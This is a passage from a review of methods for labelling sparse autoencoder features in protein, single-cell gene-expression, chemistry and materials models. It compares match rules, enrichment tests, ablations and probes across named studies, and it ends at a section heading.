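Many features respond to a single protein family, and for these InterPro is a more natural vocabulary than Swiss-Prot's domains and sites. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2. They tested how well each feature's activations in a protein predicted whether the protein belonged to a particular InterPro family, and called the feature family-specific if the F1 exceeded 0.7 at some threshold. They took their test proteins from Swiss-Prot and clustered them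 at 30% sequence identity to limit the influence of near-duplicates.

This test gives one yes-or-no result per protein, so it doesn't matter how much of a domain the feature covers. But the resulting label doesn't show where in the protein the feature is active. Adams and colleagues describe a feature that is strongly active on the central helix of beta-lactamases, the enzymes that bacteria use to break down penicillin, but only weakly active on similar helices in other proteins. Its label needs both "beta-lactamase", to identify the proteins, and "helix", to identify the kind of structure.

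The researchers therefore also sorted features by the shape of their activity, using rules based only on the activations and not on a database. A "point" feature is active on single amino acids, a "periodic" one at regular intervals, a "motif" feature on a continuous stretch, and a "domain" feature on nearly the whole sequence.

Other features are generic. One responds to disordered regions (those with no fixed structure) in many protein families. Adams and colleagues found several features for helices rather than a single one, each responding to a narrower case, such as the start of a helix, a helix buried inside the protein, or a helix of a certain length. They conclude that the model represents a protein by a combination of generic and family-specific features.

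Which features count as family-specific depends on the F1 cut-off. A feature that is active in half of a family's members and in no other protein has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. Its F1 is 0.67, so it does not count as family-specific, even though it responds to a narrower group of proteins than the family. The features that fail the test can therefore include subfamily detectors as well as generic features.

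Adams and colleagues found the most family-specific features in the early to middle layers. They also found more when the SAE allowed fewer features to be active at once and when its dictionary was larger. They suggest that a protein's family is the most useful information for reconstructing the activations, so an SAE with few active features represents families first.

Adams and colleagues also trained linear probes on SAE features to predict four properties: the local structure at each position, the protein's location in the cell, its melting temperature, and whether hamster cells used in drug manufacturing could produce it. These probes did about as well as probes trained on raw activations, and better on local structure in most layers. Their advantage is that a biologist can look up the feature behind each weight. Among the features with large weights, Adams and colleagues recognised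 known sequence patterns that affect heat stability and location. Some predictive features had no known function, and they treat these as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms.

### Thousands of concepts at once

In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) used a much larger vocabulary. They trained Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose chat model, to predict protein structures and then to answer questions about what the proteins do. The chat model receives each amino acid as a list of numbers from ESM-C, a protein language model with 6 billion parameters that they left unchanged. While predicting the structure, the chat model stores vectors for every amino acid at every layer. Lu and colleagues call these stored vectors its memory, and they are its only access to the protein when it answers a question.

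They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on the ESM-C input and on the memory, both before and after fine-tuning the model to predict Gene Ontology terms. They took labels from annotations of 100,000 proteins, which gave 562 concepts for single amino acids (such as bound molecules, modifications and local structure) and 8,714 for whole proteins (such as families, domains, enzyme classes and Gene Ontology terms).

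With 9,276 concepts, each feature has many chances to match one by luck. Lu and colleagues therefore labelled a feature only if it predicted the concept better than an equally large untrained dictionary did on proteins set aside for testing, rather than using a fixed cut-off. The first column of the table gives the share of live features (those that are ever active) with a label. The other columns give the number of concepts with a dedicated feature.

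| SAE trained on | Features labelled | Domains, repeats and motifs (179) | Binding sites (141) | Active sites (69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-C input | 21.3% | 37 | 17 | 7 |
| Memory before Gene Ontology training | 13.6% | 50 | 32 | 13 |
| Memory after Gene Ontology training | 13.7% | 64 | 35 | 19 |
| Untrained dictionary | 1.1% | – | – | – |

The ESM-C input has the most labelled features but the fewest concepts with a feature of their own. Most of its labelled features detect families, and many features can share the same family terms without adding a binding site or an active site to the concepts covered.

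Lu and colleagues attribute the additional features for functional sites to learning to fold. Most of these features were present before the Gene Ontology training, but by then the model had also been trained on protein function, using data that included active sites for 26,450 proteins and binding sites for 50,319. Some of the new features may therefore exist because the model had learned the experts' annotations directly. ESM-2 learned only from sequences, so its matches do not have this problem.

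Like the recombinase feature, most labelled features in these SAEs are active on a few amino acids in each member of a family or domain. Only about one in a hundred is specific to a kind of amino acid. The clearest is active on the histidines that bind ubiquinone, a molecule that carries electrons in cells, with an F1 of 0.96. Features for cysteines in disulfide bonds and for signal peptides, which direct a protein to its destination, scored 0.75 and 0.68. Lu and colleagues regard their label scores as lower bounds because they counted every missing annotation as a negative.

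### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

It is tempting to line these results up and ask which model has the most interpretable features.

| | Simon and Zou | Parsan and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | ESM-2, 8 million parameters | ESM-2, 3 billion parameters | ESM-C, 6 billion parameters |
| Features in the dictionary | 10,240 | 20,480 | 16,384 |
| Concepts | 433 | 476 | 9,276 |
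| Rule for a match | F1 above 0.5 | F1 above 0.5 | Better than an untrained dictionary |
| Feature coverage | Up to 25% | Up to 13% | 21.3% of live features |
| Concept coverage | 33% | 49% | 10–21%, depending on the type of site |

The smallest and weakest model would rank first by feature coverage, and the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 would rank first by concept coverage. Neither ranking means much, because a feature can gain or lose its label without any change in the model.

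The rule for a match can by itself change whether a feature gets a label. The recombinase feature fails if recall is counted by amino acid but passes easily if it is counted by domain. The broad beta-barrel feature has an F1 of 0.611, so it gets a label under Simon and Zou's cut-off of 0.5 but would lose it under the cut-off of 0.7 that Adams and colleagues used for families. The vocabulary matters just as much. If a feature represents a protein family whose domain is not among Simon and Zou's 433 concepts, it has no match there, but the family may well be among the 8,714 protein-level concepts in the RumiFold study.

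The denominators differ too. If a dictionary has 10,000 features, of which 2,000 have labels and 4,000 are never active, its feature coverage is 20% of all features but 33% of live ones. If a larger dictionary replaces one kinase feature with ten narrower ones, all ten can receive the label "protein kinase", which adds nine labelled features without changing concept coverage.

Comparisons within a study are safer because most of these choices stay fixed. Lu and colleagues used the same proteins, concepts and dictionary size for the ESM-C input and for RumiFold's memory, so the drop from 21.3% to 13.6% reflects a difference in what the SAEs found in each. Parsan and colleagues' comparison of the two sizes of ESM-2 is almost as well controlled, except that the pressure towards sparsity was unequal. To rank ESM-C against ESM-2, researchers would have to score both on the same proteins with the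 same concepts and matching rule, and repeat the comparison at several dictionary sizes and levels of sparsity.

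## Gene and cell features labelled by enrichment tests

Swiss-Prot marks individual amino acids, so Simon and Zou could count how often a protein feature was active in the right places. Models of gene activity need a different method, because gene databases list the genes that take part in a process but not the cells in which it is under way. Two such models, Geneformer and scGPT, were trained on tens of millions of cells measured by single-cell RNA sequencing, which records how much RNA a cell makes from each gene. They take the genes of a single cell as input, and a feature may be active on any of them. Researchers usually list the genes on which a feature is most active and test whether any biological term is unusually common among them.

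### Testing a list of genes

Biologists have long used this procedure, called an enrichment test or over-representation analysis, to interpret experiments. Suppose that $N$ genes could have appeared on the list, and $K$ of them belong to a certain pathway. The list has $n$ genes, of which $k$ belong to the pathway. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that a random list of the same length would contain at least $k$ pathway genes:

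$$p = \sum_{i=k}^{\min(n,K)} \frac{\binom{K}{i}\binom{N-K}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

Each feature goes through this test for thousands of terms, so some low p-values will arise by chance. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction sorts the $m$ p-values from lowest to highest and finds the largest $j$ for which

$$p_{(j)} \le \frac{j}{m} \cdot 0.05$$

The feature then receives the $j$ terms with the lowest p-values as labels. This is meant to keep the expected share of false labels to 5%.

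The correction takes the p-values as given, and they depend heavily on $N$, the size of the background. Suppose three of a feature's 20 top genes lie in a pathway containing 200 of the genome's 20,000 genes. A random list of 20 genes from the genome would contain three or more pathway genes about 0.1% of the time. But the feature can be active only on genes that the cell expresses. If the cell expresses 2,000 genes, including 100 from the pathway, a random list of 20 expressed genes would contain three or more pathway genes about 7% of the time.

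Even after correction for multiple testing, which features get a label depends on the background. If 1,000 terms are tested and only one has a low p-value, that p-value must be 0.00005 or less. A feature with 20 genes meets this threshold with four pathway genes when the background is the genome, but needs seven when the background is the cell's own genes. A feature with four, five or six pathway genes would therefore get a label only because the test used the wrong background.

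This mistake is common. Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues (2022), in *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis*, examined 186 published articles and found that 95% of over-representation analyses used an inappropriate background or did not describe one. When they reanalysed seven datasets with the whole genome as background, the significant terms overlapped by only 44% on average with those found using the correct background. They expect the problem to be worse for single-cell data, where only a few thousand genes are detected.

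Software can also get the correction wrong. Ziemann, Schroeter and Bora (2024), in *Two subtle problems with overrepresentation analysis*, found that some popular tools leave out of the correction every term that has no gene on the list, which makes $m$ too small and the results too favourable. The error was larger for lists of fewer than 500 genes. The shortest list they tried had 125 genes, and lists for neural network features are often much shorter.

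### An atlas of Geneformer and scGPT

Schuster's *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (2024) used Gene Ontology terms to automatically label SAE features from single-cell models. Kendiukhov's *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) did this on a much larger scale, with TopK SAEs for every layer of Geneformer and scGPT.

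| | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 18 | 12 |
| Cells used for the SAEs | 2,000 from K562, a leukaemia cell line | 3,000 from immune tissue, kidney and lung |
| Features per layer | 4,608 | 2,048 |
| Live features in all layers | 82,525 | 24,527 |
| Features with a label | 52.4% | 31.0% |

For each feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes with the highest average activation and tested them against five databases. Gene Ontology, KEGG and Reactome supplied biological processes and pathways, STRING supplied protein interactions, and TRRUST supplied the known targets of transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on or off. For example, one first-layer feature with CDK1 and CDC20 among its top genes was labelled "cell cycle".

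Labelled Geneformer features had nearly eight terms each on average. Almost nine in ten of these terms came from Gene Ontology or Reactome, where broad and narrow terms share many genes. The share of features with a label fell from 58.6% in the first layer to 45.4% in the ninth, then rose and fell again. Kendiukhov interprets the dip as a sign of more abstract computation, but the labels alone are not enough to tell whether the features are more abstract or just harder to describe with these databases.

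The atlas paper does not state which genes the enrichment tests used as background. Each K562 cell contributed 2,028 genes on average, but the genes differed between cells, so the right background is every gene that appeared in at least one cell. This set would be larger than 2,028 genes and probably far smaller than the whole genome. If the tests used the whole genome instead, some labels may only reflect which genes K562 cells express.

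The gap between 52.4% and 31.0% is also hard to interpret. Kendiukhov suggests that scGPT spreads information more evenly because it takes expression levels as input, whereas Geneformer takes only the order of the genes. But the two models' SAEs were also trained on different cells and had different numbers of features.

A control like Simon and Zou's neurons or shuffled model would show how easy it is to get a label. Kendiukhov reports no such control, but *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* compares SAE features with neurons in another single-cell model, AIDO.Cell. About 64% of the SAE features received a Gene Ontology label, compared with about 34% of the neurons. A test that labels a third of the neurons is not very demanding. *SAEs on AIDO.Cell*, a blog post about the same features, notes that even a term as generic as "cellular process" can count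 as a label.

In the four Geneformer layers that Kendiukhov checked, 95% to 98.5% of the unlabelled features belong to groups of features that tend to be active together and that include labelled ones. This suggests that most unlabelled features are not random noise, but Kendiukhov concedes that the evidence is weak, because each layer has only 6 to 12 such groups and they contain nearly all its features. The unlabelled features may well matter to the model, since *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) found that they dominate the connections leading out of one Geneformer layer.

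### What an enrichment label claims

An enrichment label means that a feature's top genes include more members of a term than a random list would. It is not evidence about the rest of the feature's activity or about most of the term's genes. Suppose seven of a feature's 20 top genes belong to a pathway with 100 expressed genes. That is enough for a label in the example above, even with the correct background. If the feature is active only on those 20 genes, its precision is 0.35, its recall is 0.07, and its F1 is about 0.12, well below the cut-off of 0.5 that Simon and Zou used. The 52.4% for Geneformer therefore cannot be compared with the 25% for ESM-2.

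The label also doesn't show why the genes go together. Cells often express the genes of a pathway at the same time, so a feature that tracks genes with similar expression will tend to receive a pathway label, even if the network doesn't represent what the pathway does or which genes control others.

### Ablating labelled features

To find out whether Geneformer uses its labelled features, Kendiukhov ablated 50 of them, one at a time, in layer 11. All 50 had many labels. The test compared the change in the model's output at genes belonging to the feature's term with the change at all other genes:

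$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|\text{average change at the term's genes}|}{|\text{average change at other genes}|}$$

The median ratio across the 50 features was 2.36. The ratio was above 2 for 30 features and above 10 for six. The highest ratio, 114.5, was for a feature labelled "negative regulation of cell differentiation", whose ablation had almost no average effect on other genes.

These results show that the model's output depends on the features, but they are weaker evidence that the labels are accurate. Ablating a feature directly changes the activations only at genes where it was active, and each feature got its label because its most active genes included members of the term. The ratio would therefore probably be above 1 even if the label described the feature poorly. A stricter test would compare the term's genes with other genes on which the feature is equally active.

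In scGPT, the median specificity was 0.98, and none of the 50 features reached 2. However, Kendiukhov had not saved the cells' expression levels and had to set every gene to the same value, 1.0. scGPT relies on these levels, so Kendiukhov thinks the test probably underestimated the specificity. The result is therefore weak evidence for or against the scGPT labels.

### Knocking down transcription factors

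A harder test is whether the features reflect how genes control each other. Kendiukhov used published data from K562 cells in which experimenters had suppressed one gene at a time with CRISPR interference. He ran 20 cells for each of 100 suppressed genes through Geneformer and looked for layer-11 features that were more or less active than in untreated cells. Of the 100 genes, 48 were transcription factors with known targets in TRRUST. If the features reflect gene control, those that change when a transcription factor is suppressed should have unusually many of its known targets among their top genes.

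Suppressing 92 of the 100 genes changed at least one feature, so the features do respond to changes in the cell. But the feature changes matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors (6.2%), below the 30% Kendiukhov had set as the criterion for success.

SAEs trained only on K562, a single cell line, might lack features for many transcription factors, so Kendiukhov trained new SAEs on a mixture of K562 cells and cells from immune tissue, kidney and lung. In the same layer, 5 of the 48 factors passed, but none of the original three was among them. In 48 tests at the usual 5% level, chance could produce two or three passes, so both results give little evidence of a real effect.

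Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation is in Geneformer, which has learned which genes are expressed together but hardly any of the regulation behind it. The labels are consistent with this conclusion, since a feature can have a correct pathway label without representing any regulation. But the test could also have failed for reasons unrelated to the model.

### The limits of the target list

Han, Shim and colleagues (2015), in *TRRUST*, built the first version of the database by text-mining about 20 million abstracts for relevant sentences, which they then curated by hand. It had 8,015 interactions for 748 transcription factors. Kendiukhov used version 2. *A Static Magnetic Field Inhibits the Migration and Telomerase Function*, a cancer study that also used version 2, reports that it has 8,444 interactions for 800 human factors, an average of between ten and eleven targets per factor.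 *The Functional Consequences of Variation in Transcription Factor Binding* found that in human cells each factor bound near a median of 1,922 genes. Many of these genes may not be true targets, but TRRUST records only relationships that someone has studied and described.

Such short lists are hard to match. On average, only 2.54 features responded to each suppressed gene, leaving about 50 top genes to compare with a factor's known targets. If the features responded to real targets missing from TRRUST, the test would count this as a failure.

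Known targets may also fail to respond in real cells. *Functional redundancy of transcription factors* reports that in yeast, knocking out a factor leaves most of the genes it binds unaffected, because other factors can take over. Responses can also be unspecific. *Genome-scale identification of transcription factors that mediate an inflammatory network* reports that suppressing each of six factors in human breast cells changed expression in similar ways, with a shared decrease in 14% of all expressed genes. If K562 cells behave like this, even a perfect model of them would show similar feature changes for different factors. Kendiukhov does not report how many of the 48 factors would pass if the test used measured expression changes instead of features, so it is unclear how much of the failure is due to Geneformer.

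A later study by Kendiukhov, *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models* (2026), supports part of this objection. Kendiukhov ablated features, recorded which features in later layers changed, and paired the top genes of each ablated feature with those of the features that changed. These pairs matched TRRUST only 1.12 times as often as expected by chance, but they matched a list based on ChIP-seq, which finds where a factor binds to DNA, 2.06 times as often. The ChIP-seq list has the opposite weakness, since it includes more than a third of all possible pairs. When Kendiukhov compared the pairs with the measured effects of suppressing genes in K562 cells, the direction of change agreed 52.08% of the time, against 52.06% expected by chance. For pairs on the ChIP-seq list, agreement was 0.89 percentage points above chance, so the models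 do reflect regulation, but very weakly.

An incomplete list can also make a model look better than it is. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, trained a version of scGPT on simulated cells with 128 genes and fully known regulatory links. They scored how much an altered gene contributed to the model's prediction for each other gene. To imitate partial knowledge, they checked these scores only against the direct targets among the six genes that had changed most. The scores matched these targets far better than random targets, but no better than they matched targets in rewired networks where every gene kept its number of regulators and targets. The scores reflected how strongly genes changed rather than whether the altered gene controlled them directly.

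### Ranking genes by their influence

Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, replaced the list of top genes with a measure of each gene's influence. They trained SAEs on the vectors that scGPT and a smaller model, scVI, produce for whole immune cells, so their features are active on cells, not on genes. For each feature, they took the ten cells with the highest activation and compared each one with the three most similar cells in which the feature was inactive. They then replaced the expression of one gene at a time with its value in the comparison cell. The influence of gene $l$ on feature $i$ is

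$$a_l = f_i(\mathbf{x}) - f_i(\mathbf{x}^{(l)})$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the original cell and $\mathbf{x}^{(l)}$ is the same cell with gene $l$ replaced. A gene that merely tends to be highly expressed in the same cells gets a score near zero. When Claye and colleagues replaced the top-scoring genes together, the feature's activation fell further than when they replaced the genes whose expression differed most between active and inactive cells.

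They labelled the features in two ways. An immunologist studied the ranked genes for 20 features and 20 neurons from each model without knowing which were which. Separately, a program looked for Gene Ontology processes whose genes clustered near the top of the ranking. This method, gene set enrichment analysis, needs no cut-off at 20 genes and uses the genes the model receives as its background. However, the program chose the best of many processes for each feature and accepted p-values below 0.005, so some of the weaker labels may be due to chance.

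The immunologist and the program each interpreted more features than neurons, but nearly half of the features had no interpretation from either. When both labelled a feature, their labels could be quite different.

| Feature | Immunologist's label | Gene Ontology label |
|---|---|---|
| scGPT, 28 | Terminal differentiation of keratinised squamous epithelia | Keratinocyte differentiation |
| scVI, 9 | Activated antigen-presenting cells | Positive regulation of canonical NF-kappaB signal transduction |
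| scVI, 13 | Plasmacytoid dendritic cells | Positive regulation of immune response |

The immunologist's and the program's labels for the scGPT feature nearly agree. For the scVI features, the immunologist named types of cell, which the program could not do because its vocabulary contained only biological processes. It returned the nearest process instead, which for feature 13 is broad enough to fit many immune cells. The program is also limited by gaps in annotation, which exist partly because biologists have studied some genes much more than others. Claye and colleagues found that 270 of scGPT's 1,200 input genes, and 5,113 of scVI's 8,000, had no biological process in the ontology. These genes cannot contribute to a feature's label, however strongly they influence the feature.

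## Labels from measured quantities: protein geometry and materials properties

A vocabulary of measured quantities has no annotation gaps, because a program can compute them for any item. It can measure how sharply a protein's backbone bends at any amino acid, or estimate the band gap of any crystal, whether or not a specialist has studied it. But these quantities come in degrees and tend to vary together, which makes a match between a feature and a quantity harder to interpret.

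### Matching a feature to a quantity

The simplest method is to correlate a feature's activation with the measured quantity over many items. Researchers can also train a probe to predict the quantity from a whole layer, as McGrath and colleagues did for mobility in chess. In the other direction, they can train a classifier to predict from a set of measured quantities whether a single feature is active on each item.

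Such a classifier gives each item a score, and the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) measures how well the scores rank the active items above the rest. A common way to calculate it is

$$\text{PR-AUC} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{k}{r_k}$$

where $n$ is the number of active items and $r_k$ is the position of the $k$-th active item on the ranked list. Each fraction is the precision at that point on the list. Suppose a feature is active on 4 of 400 amino acids, and the classifier ranks them 2nd, 5th, 12th and 40th. The score is (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.25 + 0.1)/4, or about 0.31. A random ranking would score about 0.02 here, and on longer lists it would approach the share of active items, 0.01. The classifier is therefore far better than chance, yet nine of its top twelve amino acids are wrong.

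Labels are ambiguous when the measured quantities are correlated. Along a protein helix, the backbone bends and twists at a steady rate, and its ends are closer together than those of an extended strand. A feature that is active on helices will therefore match curvature, torsion and compactness, and the scores cannot show which of these the network represents, if any.

Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic (2025), in *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this ambiguity in SMI-TED, a model trained on molecules written as text. On average, each computed property of a molecule had a rank correlation of at least 0.3 with 6.4 SAE features and 65.8 neurons. That threshold is low, since a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation in ranks. Each property matched an average of only 1.08 principal components, the directions along which activations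 vary most, but the 100 strongest matches involved just three components, so each had many possible labels. The 100 strongest matches for the SAE involved 100 different features.

Chemical structure also supplies yes-or-no concepts that need no curator. *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (2026) defines such concepts in SMARTS, a notation for patterns of atoms and bonds, so a program can check any molecule for them. One SAE feature detected nitrate groups, which occur in 0.1% of the training molecules, with an F1 of 1.0, while the best neuron reached 0.056.

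### Backbone geometry in ESM-2

Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, predicted feature activity from protein shape. They used the same small ESM-2 model as Simon and Zou and trained new SAEs, each with 10,240 features, on layers 2, 4 and 6. For each protein, they took the structure predicted by DeepMind's AlphaFold and reduced it to a chain of points, one carbon atom per amino acid. They described each amino acid by the window of 21 amino acids centred on it.

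The description consists of 44 numbers. Many of them summarise curvature, torsion (how the chain twists out of a plane) and planarity, over the whole window or parts of it. For curvature, the researchers first calculated the chain's direction at each point $c_i$ and then compared neighbouring directions:

$$T_i = \frac{c_{i+1}-c_{i-1}}{\lVert c_{i+1}-c_{i-1}\rVert}, \qquad \kappa_i = \lVert T_{i-1}\times T_i\rVert$$

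The curvature $\kappa_i$ is the sine of the angle between the two directions, so it is 0 where the chain runs straight. Other descriptors count contacts, which are amino acids outside the window but within 8 or 12 ångströms of its centre. Five descriptors give the share of amino acids of a certain type, such as charged or aromatic.

For each feature, the researchers selected up to 500 of the proteins on which it was most active. They counted the feature as active on an amino acid if its activation there was in the top fifth of its non-zero activations. They then trained a gradient-boosted classifier, which adds up the outputs of 80 small decision trees, to predict the active amino acids from the 44 descriptors. Because the feature is active somewhere in every selected protein, the classifier learns where in these proteins the feature is active, but not what distinguishes them from other proteins.

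To test for significance, Setlur and colleagues shuffled the active positions within each protein 100 times, recalculated the PR-AUC after each shuffle, and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to the resulting p-values. They ran similar tests for InterPro labels on individual amino acids and for position in the sequence, such as the first ten amino acids.

### Significance and predictive strength

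| | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of features with a significant match** | | | |
| Geometry | 84.4% | 92.8% | 94.5% |
| InterPro label on individual amino acids | 42.0% | 61.5% | 67.7% |
| Position in the sequence | 62.2% | 79.2% | 71.4% |
| **PR-AUC of the significant geometric matches** | | | |
| Below 0.3 | 95.2% | 81.7% | 91.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 3.3% | 12.2% | 6.5% |
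| Above 0.6 | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.6% |

At layer 4, geometry is significantly related to 92.8% of features, but the relation is usually weak. Only about 1,740 of the 10,240 features (17%) have a geometric predictor that scores above 0.3 on held-out proteins, and about 575 have one above 0.6. Layer 6 has the largest number of significant matches but fewer than half as many strong ones as layer 4.

The two measures differ so much because significance shows only that a score is unlikely to be due to chance. Features are active on about 1% of amino acids, and the median score for shuffled positions was 0.007. With hundreds of test proteins, even a PR-AUC of 0.03 could be clearly significant, although the predictor would be wrong about nearly all the amino acids it picked out. Setlur and colleagues therefore concentrate on geometric matches above 0.3.

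The test is also easy to pass. When 92.8% of features are significant, the correction accepts any p-value up to about 0.046, so a feature passes if at most three of its 100 shuffles score as high as the real positions. Shuffling also breaks up runs of neighbouring active amino acids. Geometry changes gradually along the chain, since neighbouring windows share 20 of their 21 amino acids, so a feature active in runs may match some descriptor by chance more easily than scattered positions do. A stricter test would keep the runs intact by sliding each protein's activity pattern along the chain. Setlur and colleagues checked for overfitting by retraining the layer-4 classifiers on shuffled positions, which reduced the number of significant features by only about 0.3%.

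The gap between 92.8% and 61.5% also does not show that the features represent shape more than function, because the geometric classifier can combine 44 descriptors in whatever way suits each feature, whereas an InterPro match relies on a single label. Even position in the sequence, which has little to do with either shape or function, is significant for 79.2% of the layer's features.

### Four features in one domain

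Geometry is more informative where a database label is too broad. Four layer-4 features all match InterPro's "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain", and the geometric predictor for each scores above 0.65. Setlur and colleagues compared their activity on one human kinase, Q15120 in UniProt:

| Feature | Where it is active |
|---|---|
| 6775 | First and last thirds of a helix-rich region at one end |
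| 5508 | Middle third of the same region |
| 9608 | Stretches connecting this region to the next helix-rich region |
| 8254 | The next helix-rich region, towards the end of the structure |

The InterPro label is correct for all four but doesn't show this division of the domain. Simon and Zou had to inspect their kinase features individually to tell them apart, whereas the geometric method can automate the search for such differences.

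For a whole layer, the researchers compared how much each feature's classifier relied on each of the 44 descriptors. They called two features distinguishable if their importance scores had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Layer 4 had 578 groups of features with a shared InterPro label, and they report that 77.5% were distinguishable.

This percentage may be too high, because many of the descriptors are correlated. If two descriptors carry nearly the same information, two classifiers may rely on different ones even though their features respond to the same shape. The measure can also miss real differences, because importance has no sign. The classifiers for a sharp-bend feature and a straight-stretch feature could both rely on curvature and look the same. The active positions are better evidence that the four features differ, since comparing them doesn't depend on the importances.

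Computed labels are also available for proteins that no curator has studied. Setlur and colleagues applied their classifiers to 50,000 families of proteins known only from DNA in environmental samples. For 376 layer-4 features, the median PR-AUC on these proteins exceeded 0.5. Between them, the layer's features reached that score on 3,875 families (7.75%). The result describes these proteins' shapes but does not identify their functions.

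### Ablation and predicted structures

Setlur and colleagues tested whether ESM-2 uses such features by ablating some of them at layer 4. This version of ESM-2 does not output a full structure, so they looked at its predictions of which amino acids are in contact. For one of these features, 373, the strongest descriptor is the average distance along the chain between amino acids in contact. As they reduced the feature's activation in ten steps on the 20 proteins that activate it most, this average changed steadily in the predicted contacts.

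In a larger test on 200 features and 947 proteins, many ablations changed the measure linked to the ablated feature more than ablations of similarly sparse control features did. This is better evidence than a match score alone that the model's output depends on the features in the way their labels suggest. However, a contact map shows only which amino acids are close together, so the test suits contact descriptors better than curvature or torsion. The direction of the effect for feature 373 is also unclear, because the paper's text describes a fall in predicted contacts between amino acids at intermediate distances along the chain, while the figure caption describes a rise.

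Using AlphaFold's structures introduces some circularity. AlphaFold and ESM-2 both learned from protein sequences, so a feature may match the predicted geometry because the two models make similar mistakes. Setlur and colleagues acknowledged this and repeated the analysis on experimentally determined structures for seven proteins, using one feature per protein. The scores differed by at most 0.031.

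That is reassuring for these seven proteins, but seven is a small sample. In five of them, the predicted and experimental structures differed by less than half an ångström, so similar scores were almost guaranteed. AlphaFold's confidence scores are also high for most Swiss-Prot proteins. The problem is more serious for the environmental proteins, whose predicted structures are less reliable.

### Materials properties and composition

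The evidence for materials is thinner. Most studies of crystal models probe whole layers instead of labelling individual features. Gouvêa, De Breuck and colleagues (2025), in *Combining feature-based approaches with graph neural networks and symbolic regression*, come closer. They took individual activations from several materials networks, used simpler models to find the standard descriptors that best predicted each one, and fitted a formula that approximates the activation from those descriptors. But materials descriptors are correlated too, so different formulas may predict the same activation well. When researchers at the Tokyo Institute of Technology grouped 2,681 compounds by a network's internal features, the compounds in each group shared elemental composition, coordination, bond lengths and bond angles all at once.

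Composition is the main confound. The elements in a crystal already predict much about its properties, so a probe can score well even if the network has learned little beyond the chemical formula. In *Atom-JEPA*, Petersen, Tirsgaard and colleagues (2026) tested for this with a network trained on 1.7 million crystal structures without property labels. They fitted linear probes to 50,000 of the crystals, with no formula appearing in both the training and test sets. The table compares the $r^2$ of these probes with that of a linear model given only the share of each element and the number of atoms.

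| Quantity | Composition and atom count | Network activations |
|---|---|---|
| Formation energy | 0.821 | 0.712 |
| Band gap | 0.493 | 0.446 |
| Coordination (average number of neighbours within 3 ångströms) | 0.794 | 0.814 |

The 0.712 result is not good evidence on its own that the network represents formation energy, because composition, atom count and simple geometric measures gave an $r^2$ of 0.861 without the activations. Adding the activations raised this to 0.908, so they do contain some further information. The evidence is clearer for symmetry. A crystal and its nearest neighbours in the network's activations had the same space group, one of 230 types of crystal symmetry, 69.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% for its nearest neighbours by composition.

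In *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable*, Stepurko and Laulainen (2026) probed two interatomic potentials, networks that predict the energy of a structure and the forces on its atoms. They used boosted-tree probes and 154,875 crystals from the Materials Project.

| Property | Composition alone | ORB-v3 | UMA-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formation energy ($r^2$) | 0.890 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
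| Band gap ($r^2$) | 0.698 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
| Crystal system, a coarse grouping by symmetry (F1) | 0.520 | 0.622 | 0.817 |

The formation energy result is unsurprising because both models were trained on energies, but neither was trained on band gaps. Training improved the band gap score by 0.27 to 0.30 over the same networks with random weights. Linear probes did substantially worse than boosted trees on band gap and crystal system, so the trees may be computing part of the answer themselves. Stepurko and Laulainen note that their results do not show whether the models use any of this information.

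In one control, the researchers rotated the crystals at random, and the crystal-system probe's F1 on all of UMA-S's activations fell from 0.897 to 0.408. The label was misleading because the probe had relied on the orientation in which the Materials Project stores its structures. The 0.817 in the table comes from activations that rotation does not affect.

A high $r^2$ can also hide large errors, because it depends on how widely the property varies in the sample:

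$$r^2 = 1 - \left(\frac{\text{typical error}}{\text{standard deviation of the property}}\right)^2$$

For energy above hull, a measure of a crystal's stability, the UMA-S probe reached 0.960 with a typical error of 90 meV per atom. Petersen and colleagues' best linear model reached only 0.136, but its average error was smaller, at 11.7 meV per atom. Their sample included only crystals 0 to 50 meV per atom above hull, so there was little variation to explain.

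Labels may not carry over from one model to another either. Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, tried to reconstruct the activations of each of four potentials from those of the others with a linear map. The average error was 0.66, where 0 is perfect and 1 is about as bad as always guessing the mean. By contrast, Stepurko and Laulainen mapped UMA-S's activations to ORB-v3's and lost at most 0.05 in probe score on any of nine properties. Two models can therefore contain much the same information about a property even if a feature of one has no close counterpart in the other.

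The labels in both probing studies come from density functional theory, an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation. The standard version underestimates measured band gaps by roughly 30–50%, so a probe that predicts the labels accurately reproduces this bias. For energies, the potentials were trained on the same kind of calculation that supplies the labels, so a close match shows that the network has learned the calculation's results, including any errors. Only experiments can show how well those results describe the real material.

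## Testing whether a label is right

A high match score doesn't prove that a label is correct. The score may also be due to chance, information already present in the input, one-sided examples, or something that usually accompanies the concept. Even a feature that does track its concept may have no effect on the model's output.

### Scores that favour broad or narrow labels

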